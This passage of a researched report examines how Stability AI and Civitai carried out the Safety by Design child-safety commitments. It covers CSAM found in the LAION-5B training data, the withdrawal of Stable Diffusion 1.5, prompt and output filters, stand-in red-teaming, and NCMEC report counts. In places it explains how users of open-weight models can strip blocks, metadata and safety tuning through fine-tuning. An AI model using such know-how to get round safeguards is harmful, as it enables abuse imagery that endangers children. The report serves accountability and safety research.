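# Stability AI and Civitai under the Safety by Design child-safety commitments

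## What the companies promised and why open models drew scrutiny

Safety by Design for Generative AI is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies began to adopt in April 2024. Signatories promise to make their products harder to use for creating or spreading sexual abuse images of children. Two American nonprofits started the scheme: Thorn, which builds software for detecting such images, and All Tech Is Human, which brings together people who work on the social effects of technology. They convened a working group with AI companies in July 2023, as they told the US standards agency NIST in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn led the group, according to *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024).

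Ten companies signed the commitments in April 2024: Stability AI, Civitai, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios. (Thorn's launch announcement (2024) omits Amazon, but Polgar's post of the same day lists all ten.) Invoke, which made image-generation software, joined in July. Stability AI develops image models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known, and lets other people build on them. Civitai runs a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them. Both companies helped write the founding paper, Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Hugging Face, which also hosts other people's models, helped write it too but is not a signatory.

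The scheme defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as images or videos of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. AIG-CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI, including both altered photographs of real children and entirely synthetic images. Thorn's wider category, child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), also includes sexualising images of children, grooming messages and requests for CSAM. Companies report CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house. In the US, people and companies reported more than 104 million files of suspected CSAM in 2023 (Thorn, 2024). AIG-CSAM was then a small but growing share. Thorn worried that investigators looking for a real child in danger would have to sift through synthetic images too, and that offenders could make new images of children who had already been abused.

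### The principles

The Safety by Design commitments consist of three principles, each with three sub-principles. "Develop" covers training, "deploy" covers release and hosting, and "maintain" covers what a company does afterwards. Four of the nine sub-principles matter most for Stability AI and Civitai.

The instruction on training data is to "detect and remove CSAM and CSEM from your training data" and to report any that is found. A common tool for this is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse files. It cannot recognise an image that is not on the list of known files. Even with no abuse material in its training data, a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore ask developers of open models to make their best efforts to keep the two out of the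 same training data.

The second sub-principle calls for "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of a model's capacity to produce abusive material, "within the bounds of law". Making CSAM is a crime in the United States even for a company testing its own safeguards, so developers cannot test a model by trying to generate it.

The third commitment covers hosting, and its wording differs for first-party and third-party hosts. First-party hosts, which offer models built by their own staff, promise to assess the models and put safeguards in place before hosting them. Third-party hosts, which offer models from outside developers, promise to host them "in a way that minimizes the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM". Civitai is a third-party host, so it falls under this looser wording, which sets no numerical target or deadline.

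The fourth concerns models built for abuse and services that "nudify" pictures of children. The instruction is to "remove from your platforms and search results these models and services."

One sub-principle covers provenance, meaning a label or signal in a file that shows AI made it and with which tool. The simplest kind is metadata, a note stored in the file that is easy to strip out. In *Safety by Design* (2025), a list of lessons from the first year, Thorn put adoption of provenance across open-source releases at "nearly zero".

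Companies accepted this text with different degrees of precision. Meta (2024) accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate". Stability AI went further than it had to by adding twenty specific measures in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), provenance by default, and checks on user inputs and model outputs. These checks work on a service that Stability AI runs itself, but it is much less clear how they could apply to a model on somebody else's computer.

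### From the developer to the user's computer

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose image model, called a base model, on a huge collection of captioned pictures. If the company releases it with "open weights", it publishes the millions or billions of numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's machines and users send in requests.

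A hobbyist who likes old woodcuts downloads the base model and fine-tunes it on a few dozen scanned prints. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. The hobbyist will probably use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation. Each layer of the base model is essentially a big table of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B at 1,000 by 8 and A at 8 by 1,000 hold 16,000 in total. The result is a small file that does nothing by itself but gives the base model a woodcut style when a user loads the two together. Any model or add-on made by altering a base model is called a derivative model.

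The hobbyist uploads the woodcut file to a website. Other people can then use it to generate pictures on computers the website runs or rents (on-site generation, in Civitai's case), or download it and run it at home. This choice greatly affects who can still intervene.

| Step | Who can filter | Who can log | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | The developer, through its choice of data and its tests | The developer | The developer, by not releasing it |
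| Publishing the weights | Nobody, once a copy is on another machine | The download site, downloads only | The developer, for its own copy only |
| Fine-tuning | The hobbyist | The hobbyist | The hobbyist, until the file is shared |
| Hosting the derivative | The website, when it reviews uploads | The website, uploads and downloads | The website, for its own copy; it can also block the same file from returning |
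| On-site generation | The website, for both requests and pictures | The website, by account | The website, by switching the model off or banning the user |
| Running it at home | The user | The user | The user |

Invoke is an example of the last two rows, because it had both a paid online service and a free program that people ran themselves. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), gives Invoke's count of abusive requests as 3,302, all of which came from the online service and were reported by Invoke to NCMEC. Invoke had no figures for the free program, which sent no data back to the company. Invoke said it had built a block on known abusive models into both versions, but the free version is open-source software under a permissive licence, so users can remove the block.

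Another weakness is that no signatory answers directly for the images used to train a hobbyist's derivative model. The developer answers for its own training data, Civitai reports that it trains no models and so has no datasets to clean, and the hobbyist has not signed the commitments. The scheme tries to address this through documentation, saying that hosts should ask uploaders to fill in a child-safety section describing what they did to prevent misuse. Civitai had not added such a section by the time of the annual report.

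In its 2025 lessons, Thorn says that a company releasing open weights must apply the same safeguards it applies to closed systems, such as data cleaning, user reporting and documented misuse testing. Data cleaning and misuse testing happen before release, while user reporting depends on users writing in. Thorn also calls for research into protections that survive later tampering, which acknowledges that existing ones may not. There is a separate dispute over whether a promise can bind at all after release.

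### How the companies report, and who checks

Nobody can enforce the principles, but each signatory agreed to publish updates on its progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report quarterly. Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed to do so, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024). Stability AI and the seven others chose to report once a year.

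Thorn surveyed the companies that reported quarterly, sometimes followed up with an interview, and compared their answers with the commitments. Its gap analysis, under the heading "Not Yet Implemented", lists what a company promised but has not reported doing. In the first round, in July 2024, Portnoff found that Civitai had no visible gap on one sub-principle, had made some progress on four and had not started two; another two did not apply to it. "No gap" can mean either that a company has done the work or that it has no work to do. Thorn saw no gap in Civitai's handling of training data because there was no training data.

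For its annual report, published in October 2025 and covering the year to April 2025, Thorn let companies either answer a survey, with a full, partial or no gap analysis, or point to a report of their own. Stability AI's entry is a link to its Annual Integrity Transparency Report. Civitai answered under each sub-principle and accepted the gap analysis. The two records are therefore hard to compare. The comparison is unfair to Civitai in one respect, because it agreed to have Thorn list its shortcomings publicly, while Stability AI's account of itself comes with no such list.

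Portnoff and Simpson write that Thorn "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" what the companies told it or the linked reports. Small errors show the consequences. Thorn had to correct its first report, which had described Civitai's checks on uploaded images as a safeguard for on-site generation, where users could not upload images. Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM, but according to a footnote, the figure refers to its nudity filter, which can miss abuse material.

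Thorn also sells detection tools to the industry it reports on. The tools had 86 corporate users in 2025, and sales paid for all of Thorn's work with platforms, according to its *2025 Impact*. OpenAI, a signatory, is a customer. This commercial tie is one more reason to want an outside auditor, although there is no evidence that it has softened the findings, and the gap lists are often unflattering.

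Thorn seems to agree that reports are not enough. On its progress page, Thorn (2025) describes them as one part of a strategy that also includes advising lawmakers and developing technical standards, which could make third-party audits possible. A working group led by Thorn sent a draft standard to a vote at the engineering body IEEE in September 2025. That December, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, that covers hosting services as well as developers.

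Reporting has become sparser. Thorn has moved everyone to a yearly cycle "for all companies who choose to participate", which is softer wording than the original agreement to publish. A second annual report would cover April 2025 to April 2026, but Thorn's progress page still had only the first in late August 2026, and Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026), dated 11 August, does not mention the initiative. August may have been too early to expect the second report, since the first came out six months after the end of the period it covered.

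Thorn's count of committed companies stood at eleven for 2025, but two of the three that had agreed to report quarterly, Metaphysic and Invoke, no longer operate as they did. Metaphysic merged into Brahma AI, part of the visual-effects group DNEG, according to Simpson Thacher's *Metaphysic Acquired by DNEG's Brahma AI* (2025). Invoke's founders joined Adobe, and its online service closed in October 2025, according to Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued*. Volunteers maintain the free program, but only the online service could collect figures to report. Other companies have drawn on the principles without visibly signing them. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the approach of the video-generation company Runway "closely aligns" with them.

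### Why Stability AI and Civitai

Most of the signatories keep their image models, if they have any, on their own servers. Stability AI describes its approach as "open-first" in *Stable Safety* and offers its models as building blocks for other developers. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the company cannot recall it. The founding paper, which Stability AI helped to write, had already identified openly shared models as the ones offenders mainly used to make new images of existing victims. Portnoff and Simpson note that, as of November 2024, the base model most popular with offenders on dark-web abuse sites was an older version of Stable Diffusion. Civitai's business depends on models that other people make and upload, and it says the number of them makes checking hard. The news site 404 Media had published critical investigations of Civitai in 2023, before it signed the commitments. When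 the pledge came out, NBC News reported in *Top AI companies commit to child safety principles* that it had found sexually suggestive depictions of what appeared to be young females on Civitai's pages.

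## Stability AI: safeguards before and after a model is released

Much of the concern about Stability AI goes back to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that it helped pay for but did not release. Runway, a video-generation company, released the model in October 2022. The model built on earlier work with the CompVis research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing power, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned images on the open web. The nonprofit LAION compiled the index with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

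Stability AI says it neither released nor maintained Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). That seems right, and there was friction over the release. Users in a Hugging Face thread, *Legal issue(s)*, discussed a takedown request, since reversed, against Runway's upload, and some blamed Stability AI for the request. But Stability AI did pay for the training, and it published the later versions itself. Runway, which published 1.5, the most notorious Stable Diffusion model, does not appear to have signed the Safety by Design commitments.

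### What was in the training data

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published the results of its search for CSAM in LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). American law barred the team from viewing the images, so it relied on several kinds of automated matching. It first ran links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe for work through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching tool. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team also looked for entries that closely resembled confirmed ones, since pictures of the same victim tended to cluster together. It found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

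That is about one link in 1.8 million. Thiel considered it a significant undercount, because lists of known images are incomplete and many of the links no longer worked. The material's effect on what the models can do is less clear. Thiel thought it probably had some influence, particularly where the same picture appeared many times, but did not claim that it mattered more than a model's ability to combine sexual content with pictures of children. Stability AI replied that the study covered the whole dataset, whereas it had trained its own models on a filtered subset. This is a reasonable objection for its own models, but it does not show how well the filter worked.

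LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, after researchers deleted more than 2,000 links, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn found what looked like another copy of the original on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

Thorn's case against Stable Diffusion 1.5 goes beyond the LAION finding. The model's training data also mixed adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, the combination that the commitments ask developers to avoid. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a June 2023 report by Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, had already found offenders using the model. Thorn therefore calls it "definitively capable" of producing child sexual abuse material and wants hosts to remove the model and its derivatives until someone rebuilds them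 without the abuse images.

Offenders still favoured the older model, version 1.5, in November 2024. According to Thorn, they usually worked with derivatives that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. Photorealistic AIG-CSAM made up around 1% of the CSAM files in the offender communities Thorn sampled, but the share of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic had risen from about 66% in June 2023 to 82.8%. Thorn concluded that cleaner initial training data would probably have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had taken the same care with theirs.

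A 2026 paper from the Council of the EU lists version 1.5 among the three most popular base models for dark-web users who own models for making AIG-CSAM. The other two are Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Stable Diffusion XL is harder for Stability AI to disown because the company released it itself, though before signing the commitments.

### The withdrawal of version 1.5

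Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the older model in December 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. Runway removed the official copy from Hugging Face eight months later, on 29 August 2024, and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. Two researchers, David Evan Harris and David Willner, had been asking the companies involved why the model was still there, and they doubted that the timing was a coincidence. According to their article in IEEE Spectrum, people downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before its removal.

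Other copies remained available. Thorn knew of no other platform that had followed Runway's example by November 2024, and Civitai still hosted derivatives of version 1.5 at the time of Thorn's 2025 annual report.

### Safeguards before release

Stability AI describes its safeguards in its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025. The safeguards begin with the choice of training data. Its image, video and 3D models are trained on open datasets and public websites, and the company also lists partner data and synthetic data among its sources. It avoids the dark web and adult sites, and it filters what it collects with classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a picture is sexual.

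Avoiding those sites helps only partly, because some of the known CSAM in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The classifiers probably help more, because a model trained on little nudity has less to combine with pictures of children. But the classifiers can still miss sexualised images of clothed children, a limitation Thorn noted in Mistral AI's nudity filter.

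Stability AI then checked its training data against two lists of known abuse images, one from Thorn and one from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. *Stability AI joins IWF's mission to make internet a safer space* (2024) reports that the company gained access to the IWF list by joining the hotline in July 2024. The company found no CSAM. This result is encouraging but limited, because the company checked only "a subset" of its current training data and does not say how large the subset was or how it was chosen. It also reports the result as "0%" rather than as a count. Hash matching also misses images that are not already on a list, which is why Thiel's team added other methods.

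Stability AI also fine-tunes its models before release to suppress harmful concepts. It uses "safety LoRAs" too, which are add-ons like the woodcut file but meant to steer a model away from unwanted content. These adjustments stay in place on the company's own servers, but someone who holds the weights can change the model again. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) put harmful requests to ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals or safety measures in any of them. The requests covered sexual, violent and private content in general, not CSAM specifically, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that popular open models come with working safeguards.

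### Testing with a stand-in

To stay within the law, Stability AI tests its models with requests for adult nudity and sexual activity instead of requests for CSAM. The reasoning appears to be that a model that cannot produce sexual images of adults lacks the sexual content it would have to combine with depictions of children. Stability AI reports that it stress-tested all of its models this way and found CSAM or CSEM issues in none of them.

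A model that fails such a test is clearly risky, but a pass is harder to interpret because the test does not cover non-nude sexualised images of children, or what a model can do after someone fine-tunes it on pornography. According to Thorn, such fine-tuning produced the derivatives most popular with offenders.

The 0% is also ambiguous. Stability AI says it retrains any model in which it finds harmful capabilities, so the figure could describe the models as first tested or as released. The company does not disclose how many models or requests the figure covers. Google told Thorn that it had developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts for child-safety testing and evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024, according to Portnoff and Simpson. Readers can judge the scale of Google's testing from these numbers, though not whether its models are safer.

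Before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3, it ran red-teaming exercises with a British police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, and the testers could not generate any CSAM. This is fairly direct evidence and deserves some weight.

The specialist officers' test produced the strongest result in the report, since they apparently tested for the harm itself. But it covers only one unaltered model, and Stability AI gives no details of the method or the number of attempts. The UK government has since moved to let designated bodies test AI models, a step the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed in *Harm without limits* (2026).

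### Filters on the company's own service

Stability AI has far more control over its paid programming interface (API), through which customers send requests to models on the company's servers. Filters check the text of each request, and a classifier screens the images and videos that users upload. The company compares uploaded images with Thorn's list of known CSAM and rejects any that match. It also screens outputs. Moderators review flagged content and a sample of the rest, and can warn users or close their accounts. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so abuse can be traced to one person behind a corporate account.

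Stability AI sent 13 reports to NCMEC during the year. They may involve fewer than 13 users, because the company can file several reports about one user, for instance after repeated attempts to upload an image. Invoke's far larger count covers abusive text requests, so the two figures can't be fairly compared. Stability AI doesn't publish the number of requests it blocked, which would better show how often people try to misuse the service.

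The 13 reports don't show what people do with downloaded models, because a model on a private computer sends nothing back to Stability AI. The company's figure of zero user reports of CSAM or CSEM violations has the same limitation, since people who make abuse images at home are unlikely to report themselves and nobody else is there to see them do it.

### What remains after a download

In 2024 Stability AI promised to include provenance data "by default in any image or video that our models output". Images and videos from its API do carry C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of the model's name and version, signed with a cryptographic certificate. But the company admits that it has not implemented provenance data for its openly released models, the kind offenders mainly use, and its current safety page mentions such data only for hosted services.

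Part of the difficulty is technical, because the weights produce a picture but separate software saves it as a file and writes the metadata. Invoke reported that its free program labelled every image, so offline software can label images. A watermark in the picture itself might be harder to remove than metadata, but Stability AI says the alternatives to C2PA it has tried reduced image quality.

Legal terms also remain. Stability AI's acceptable use policy requires users to be at least 18 and forbids them to exploit or harm children. A December 2023 news report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, quotes a rule against using the models for the "solicitation, creation, acquisition, or dissemination" of child exploitation content. Stability AI says it also applies an ethical use licence to its "most capable models".

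These terms have some value against businesses. A company that builds a product on Stability AI's models could lose its contract and damage its reputation by breaching them, and a hosting site could cite a breach of the licence when it removes a derivative. The terms do very little against an anonymous individual. Someone willing to commit a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Stability AI also cannot see what that person does, and closing an account has no effect on a model that runs without one. The Internet Watch Foundation makes a similar point about LoRA files, which people can share privately and use offline.

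### No gap analysis, and no second report so far

Stability AI met its reporting promise with its own document, so it has no "Not Yet Implemented" list. Mistral AI, which also releases open models, accepted such a list, which gives some idea of what Stability AI's might contain. Portnoff and Simpson noted that Mistral AI had not assessed whether its C2PA labels would withstand deliberate misuse and had no child-safety section in its model cards, the documents that describe each model. Stability AI's C2PA labels are just as easy to strip, and its open models have no such labels.

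The version of Stability AI's report that Thorn links to also leaves out several of the company's twenty promised measures, including warning messages for people who ask for CSAM, phased release when risks are unknown, and a child-safety section in model cards. The company may have done all of this, but without a gap analysis, readers have to compare the promises with the report themselves and cannot tell whether a missing measure was carried out.

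In February 2026 Stability AI announced that it had joined the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual abuse, after taking part in its Pathways advice programme. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* had already listed it as a new member for 2025. Membership may help Stability AI learn of new kinds of abuse sooner, but the announcement contains no new safeguards, figures or plans for an outside audit. Stability AI had promised yearly updates from 2025, but there was no sign of a 2026 report by early December.

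## Civitai: image generation on the site and the changes in its rules

Civitai can monitor and block what people generate on its own website, whereas Stability AI cannot see how people use its models once they have downloaded them. The site launched in 2022 and by November 2024 had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

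### How on-site generation worked in 2023

Civitai says it launched its image generator in September 2023. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai sent the prompts users typed on its site to a supplier called OctoML, which generated the images on Amazon's servers. Both companies could therefore block a prompt or an image, and OctoML could also drop Civitai as a customer.

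### 404 Media's investigations

404 Media's 2023 investigation *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described thousands of pornographic AI models trained on pictures of real people who had not consented. Civitai also hosted models of specific people, which users could combine with the pornographic ones. The reporters saw the resulting images on Civitai, on its Discord server and elsewhere. Their conclusion that the problem was far worse than earlier coverage had suggested is a reasonable judgement.

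404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported in November 2023 on a new feature that let users offer a reward for the best model of a requested style or person. The reward was a virtual currency that people could buy with real money. Many requests were for celebrities and influencers, nearly all of them women, but the article found at least one for a private person with no significant online presence. Bounties on private people are also a child-safety concern, since most children are private people.

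The most serious report, published on 5 December 2023, drew on leaked messages from OctoML's Slack and other internal material. In one message, someone at OctoML warned that the third most downloaded model on Civitai produced content that "could be categorized as child pornography", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023). The model was labelled as fairly safe for work. 404 Media also saw several prompts in which Civitai users tried to make such images.

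The messages are good evidence of what people at OctoML knew and feared. They do not establish that any image met the legal definition of CSAM, or how many did. Some later coverage lost this distinction. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* kept the hedge in its headline but then wrote that OctoML knew users were creating pornographic depictions of children. The finding that reflects worst on OctoML is 404 Media's report that OctoML thought the images could qualify as child pornography and "ultimately decided to keep working with the company anyway".

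Civitai declined to comment on 404 Media's follow-up story. Its founder, Justin Maier, told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the accusations were often misleading. For example, he said 404 Media had used figures from June 2023, when the image generator was still in internal testing. If so, the figures are a poor guide to what the public was making. But the objection does not address the OctoML messages, because OctoML's staff would have had the same reason for alarm about test images. Maier also said that most users were hobbyists making things such as fan fiction and anime characters, and he has argued that less than 20% of the site's content is "PG-13 or above". One user, complaining about the new filters, put the adult share at 90%. Neither number seems to come from a published count.

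### New filters and OctoML's departure

Civitai added two filters on the day of the December report. One blocked prompts that paired certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but 404 Media could still generate sexual images of other celebrities. The other was an "embedding", a small add-on that steers what a model produces. Civitai applied it automatically to prompts with mature themes to keep the model from depicting children. The company promised to prevent this only "as much as possible within the current parameters of the technology".

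By that evening Civitai had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. People evidently used the generator heavily for mature themes, but the figure doesn't measure how many requests involved minors.

OctoML first indicated that it would keep Civitai as a customer, then added its own filter that blocked all sexually explicit images. A Civitai community manager called this filter "very conservative" and referred users who felt unfairly blocked to OctoML's contact form. On Saturday 9 December OctoML ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "safe and responsible use of AI". Civitai announced the same day that it had found a potential replacement and that adult image generation might return the next day.

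The press deserves most of the credit for these changes. The Safety by Design commitments were still four months away, and OctoML had apparently known about the problem before 404 Media published anything. If another supplier was available so quickly, OctoML's exit probably put less pressure on Civitai than it seemed to at the time.

On 20 December Fortune reported that David Thiel of Stanford still thought Civitai lacked safety measures against making images of children. He may have meant the models people download from Civitai, because the new embedding worked only on the site.

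### The controls that Civitai reported to Thorn

After signing the commitments in April 2024, Civitai described a longer series of checks to Thorn, which did not verify them. Keyword filters and a classifier check each prompt. The classifier also uses the user's earlier prompts, since a request can look innocent by itself. Anyone who appears to be trying to make AIG-CSAM gets an immediate warning, and repeated attempts lead to suspension. Staff review every flagged prompt, which would have meant roughly 900 a day in the first year.

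Civitai also alters the models it runs itself, using "semi-permeable membranes" (SPMs), small add-ons that each suppress a chosen concept while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact. It trains several SPMs and merges them into one. It offers some models only for on-site generation, so that users cannot avoid these protections by downloading the model.

In the last check, classifiers scan the finished image for signs of minors and of sexual content, and staff review whatever the classifiers flag. Civitai reports confirmed AIG-CSAM to NCMEC and names the model that made the image, if it knows. It can also ban the user.

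Civitai says its output classifiers are 75% to 80% accurate. Suppose the site generates a million images, 100 of which are abusive, and a scanner is right 80% of the time on both abusive and harmless images. It would catch 80 of the abusive images and miss 20, but it would also flag about 200,000 harmless ones. Civitai's real system probably raises fewer false alarms, since an image presumably has to look both sexual and childlike to be flagged. But the company does not say whether its figure refers to missed abuse, false alarms or both. It also gave the same range in July 2024 for the models that checked uploaded pictures, so the figure may not come from tests on generated images.

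There is no accuracy figure for the prompt filter. In the report to January 2025, Civitai said it was building a new version and would have figures "in time for the next report". The next report, by Portnoff and Simpson, contains the same promise but no figures.

Drawings are particularly hard to moderate. Civitai's terms forbid photorealistic depictions of minors and any sexually exploitative depiction of a child, but not innocent pictures of children in an anime style. Civitai told Thorn that it had struggled to define consistent guidelines for telling such pictures from exploitative ones. Senior moderators decide borderline cases, and the team holds review sessions to keep its judgements consistent. That seems sensible, but it depends on those cases reaching a moderator. A classifier probably has more trouble judging age in a stylised drawing than in a photograph, and Maier says anime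 is one of the things people come to Civitai to make.

### What the totals can and cannot show

Civitai's counts became more detailed with each report. In the first report, in July 2024, Civitai could say only that it had sent 72 reports to NCMEC in the first half of the year, and it could not separate generated images from uploaded ones. The later figures start in April 2024.

| Report covering the period to | Violating prompts | Warnings shown | AIG-CSAM outputs detected | Accounts banned across the site |
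|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| October 2024 | Over 120,000 | Over 120,000 | Over 100 | Not given |
| January 2025 | 252,511 | 1,262,555 | 178 | 17,436 |
| April 2025 | 338,292 | 1,691,460 | 191 | 21,842 |

Civitai reported all 191 detected outputs to NCMEC. That is about one detected image for every 1,771 of the 338,292 violating prompts, or 0.056%. This ratio does not measure the share of abusive requests that got past the filter, because some of the images may have come from prompts that the filter never flagged. One prompt can also produce several images, and a blocked prompt produces none.

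The percentage doesn't prove that the controls work, either, because it covers only the abusive images that Civitai found. A good prompt filter and a poor output scanner would both lower it. Civitai could get a better measure by having reviewers check a random sample of the images its system did not flag, and publishing the result.

The missing information matters more because Civitai receives so many requests. In January 2025 Civitai told Portnoff that violating prompts made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests in a little over nine months. If one request in 100,000 was abusive and got past the filter, the filter would have missed more than 9,000.

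The changes between reports are also hard to interpret. By October 2024 Civitai had detected more than 100 abusive outputs, even though it had no system for scanning outputs. Those cases presumably came from user reports and from staff who reviewed flagged prompts. Civitai then introduced scanning, and between the January and April reports it detected only 13 more abusive outputs while flagging 85,781 more prompts. Perhaps the prompt filter and the SPMs had improved, so fewer abusive outputs were generated, or perhaps the scanner missed many of them.

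New violating prompts also fell, from about 130,000 in the quarter ending in January to about 86,000 in the next quarter. Bans may have driven some offenders away, but the category may also have changed. In October, Civitai said that 100,000 of its 120,000 violating prompts could have resulted in AIG-CSAM, so the other 20,000 were presumably something else, whereas the April figure covers "CSEM prompts".

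In both January and April, the number of warnings is exactly five times the number of violating prompts, so it looks as if someone calculated the first number from the second. If so, the 1.69 million warnings are no evidence of how many people were tempted, or of whether a warning deters anyone. Civitai says it warns people before it has established that a prompt is a violation, so it might instead count one violation after five warnings. But some people would presumably stop after a warning or two, and then the ratio would not be exact.

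### Uploaded images and the gaps that remained

People also upload pictures to Civitai, including ones they made elsewhere. Civitai scans these for minors and sexual content with its own classifiers and outside tools, at first from Amazon and later from the moderation company Hive. It compares faces with a database of "known individuals" to catch sexual deepfakes, and keeps a list of removed images to stop people uploading them again. By April 2025 Civitai had found 91 instances of CSAM and 242 of AIG-CSAM across the site and reported them all to NCMEC. The 242 probably include many of the 191 from the generator, so adding the two figures could count some images twice.

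Civitai did not check uploads against verified lists of known CSAM. It used its own list of images its staff had already removed, which could miss a known abuse image the first time someone uploaded it, when a verified list would catch it. In July 2024 Civitai said it was trying to get a licence for Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which would give it access to NCMEC's list. More than a year later, the annual report still described it as pursuing the licence. Stability AI had obtained lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, so Microsoft was not the only possible source. The lack of this check matters less for Civitai's image generator, which accepts no uploaded images.

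Civitai also did not show a warning to people who searched the site for abusive models. It said it still had to choose accurate triggers, write messages that did not sound accusatory and do the technical work. These tasks seem small for a company that already warned people about their prompts and had more than a year to do them.

Civitai made partial progress on provenance. By the time of the annual report, every image and video generated on the site carried metadata with a job number that could be traced to its creator. Thorn did not consider metadata alone sufficient and still listed protection against deliberate misuse as missing. Civitai said it was waiting for industry standards and better technology.

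Civitai's progress was slowest in the summer and autumn of 2024. In the report covering the period to October, it described no further progress beyond new figures and told Portnoff that "other work had taken priority". It also said that about 25% of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll went on moderation tools. Both statements could be true if the work on those tools was mostly maintenance. Civitai later hired two contractors and one full-time employee to help.

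### Nudifying tools

As of July 2024, Civitai banned tools that "nudify" pictures of people only if they were advertised as working on real images of real people. Portnoff objected that people could use a nudifying tool on a picture of a child no matter how its maker had advertised it. By January 2025, Civitai had banned any model, tool or workflow designed to nudify anyone in any context.

Enforcement lagged behind the rule. Moderators periodically searched titles and descriptions by hand, a method that would miss a tool with an innocuous name. Civitai had removed four nudifying services by January and 19 by April, but Thorn still saw no consistent process for finding them.

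This ban and the scanning of outputs are probably the best evidence that the commitments changed what Civitai did. Thorn had listed both as gaps, and Civitai had both in place two reports later. The wording of the ban also closely follows Thorn's objection. Thorn's list seems the most likely cause of the changes, though the timing alone does not prove it, because journalists were also watching Civitai.

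### Payment firms and the ban on real people

The larger changes of 2025 have a different explanation. Civitai first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to pressure from card payment processors. Civitai was vaguer in its announcement, citing scrutiny from "regulators, legislators, and the general public" and saying that some things had to change for the site to keep operating.

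Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its payment processor. In May it announced that it would "pause" card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. After that date users could not start new memberships or buy Buzz, the currency they spend on generating images. The processor had reduced Civitai's income from on-site generation, which the Safety by Design commitments give nobody the power to do.

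Civitai announced a ban on models of real people's likenesses on the same Friday. It cited pressure from payment processors and new AI regulation in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, published on 27 May. 404 Media also credited its own reporting. It has an interest in taking credit, but the claim is plausible because it had been publishing evidence about these models since 2023 and payment firms are sensitive to bad publicity. The effects of the payment firms and the new laws are harder to separate, since a processor may itself be reacting to legal risk. 404 Media's later article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to payment processors and reports that users had re-uploaded the banned models elsewhere.

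The commitments concern children and did not require a ban on models of adults, so it would be unfair to count the likeness ban as their failure. The ban may still protect some children, because a model of a real person can be used to make sexual images of a particular victim. Civitai had let users offer rewards for such models in November 2023 and did not ban them until a year and a half later, when its card payments were stopping.

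## Fine-tuned models and the limits of a promise after release

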